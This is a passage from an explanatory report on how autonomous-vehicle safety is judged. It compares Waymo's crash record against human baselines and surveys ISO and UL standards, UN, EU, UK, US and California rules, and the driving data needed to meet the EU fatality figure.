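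at each of several levels of severity, where k is a safety factor. With k = 2, the car must have less than half the human rate at every level. Waymo's record would pass for injury crashes and for serious crashes. It would not yet pass for deaths, because even with k = 1 the upper end of its confidence interval is above the human rate. The framework, however, leaves out crashes that other people's misconduct causes and the car cannot prevent, so a proper test would need different counts for Waymo.

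### What standards and laws require

Voluntary industry standards define much of the vocabulary. Koopman and Widen explain that ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions and defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves the limit to judgement. ISO 21448 applies the same goal to cars that work as designed but have an inadequate design or inadequate sensors. Under this standard, developers search for unknown dangerous scenarios until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

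UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case and continued monitoring through safety performance indicators. It also counts damage to property and the environment as losses. The developer defines how much risk is acceptable in its safety case, so two companies could conform while accepting different levels of risk. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, adds guidance on training data, testing and the argument that an AI component is safe enough.

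In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving, a global technical regulation and one for approving vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies the second as UN Regulation 185 and lists passenger and goods vehicles among those it covers. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human driver. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers need audited safety management, credible test tools and a device that records safety data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation sets no single performance metric.

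The European Union adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, in Regulation 2022/1426. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the rules take human driving as the baseline within the operational design domain and give accident statistics as an example of an acceptance criterion. As adopted, the regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers may use other measures.

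The UK Act requires a vehicle to be authorized before it counts as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to travel to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so a good crash rate alone would not be enough. The Act does not specify a crash rate that vehicles must meet. As of 2025, the government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

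US federal law does not generally require approval before a car goes on the road. As Koopman and Widen describe, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, most of which cover equipment and crash protection rather than automated driving. NHTSA can then investigate and seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. It has usually looked for a particular defect, so banning a vehicle because of its overall crash rate would be a major change.

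In California, a company needs the DMV's advance approval for where and under what conditions it deploys driverless cars. According to a Waymo filing, the DMV approved a larger operational design domain for the company on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission separately issues permits for carrying passengers, and Waymo revised its passenger safety plan for an earlier expansion. The DMV can also restrict a service after approving it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

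None of these standards and laws appears to require formal verification of a driving network, and none sets a binding crash rate for automated driving. ISO 26262 comes closest to requiring formal verification. It recommends it for conventional software units at its two strictest levels, but also accepts other methods. It also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, down to one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but these do not cover a network that works as trained and still misses a pedestrian.

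The EU's indicative figure is the nearest equivalent for the whole car. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it, from driving data alone, would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance in Waymo's record to June 2026. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new system would have to use simulation, tests and argument to support a claim that it meets the figure.
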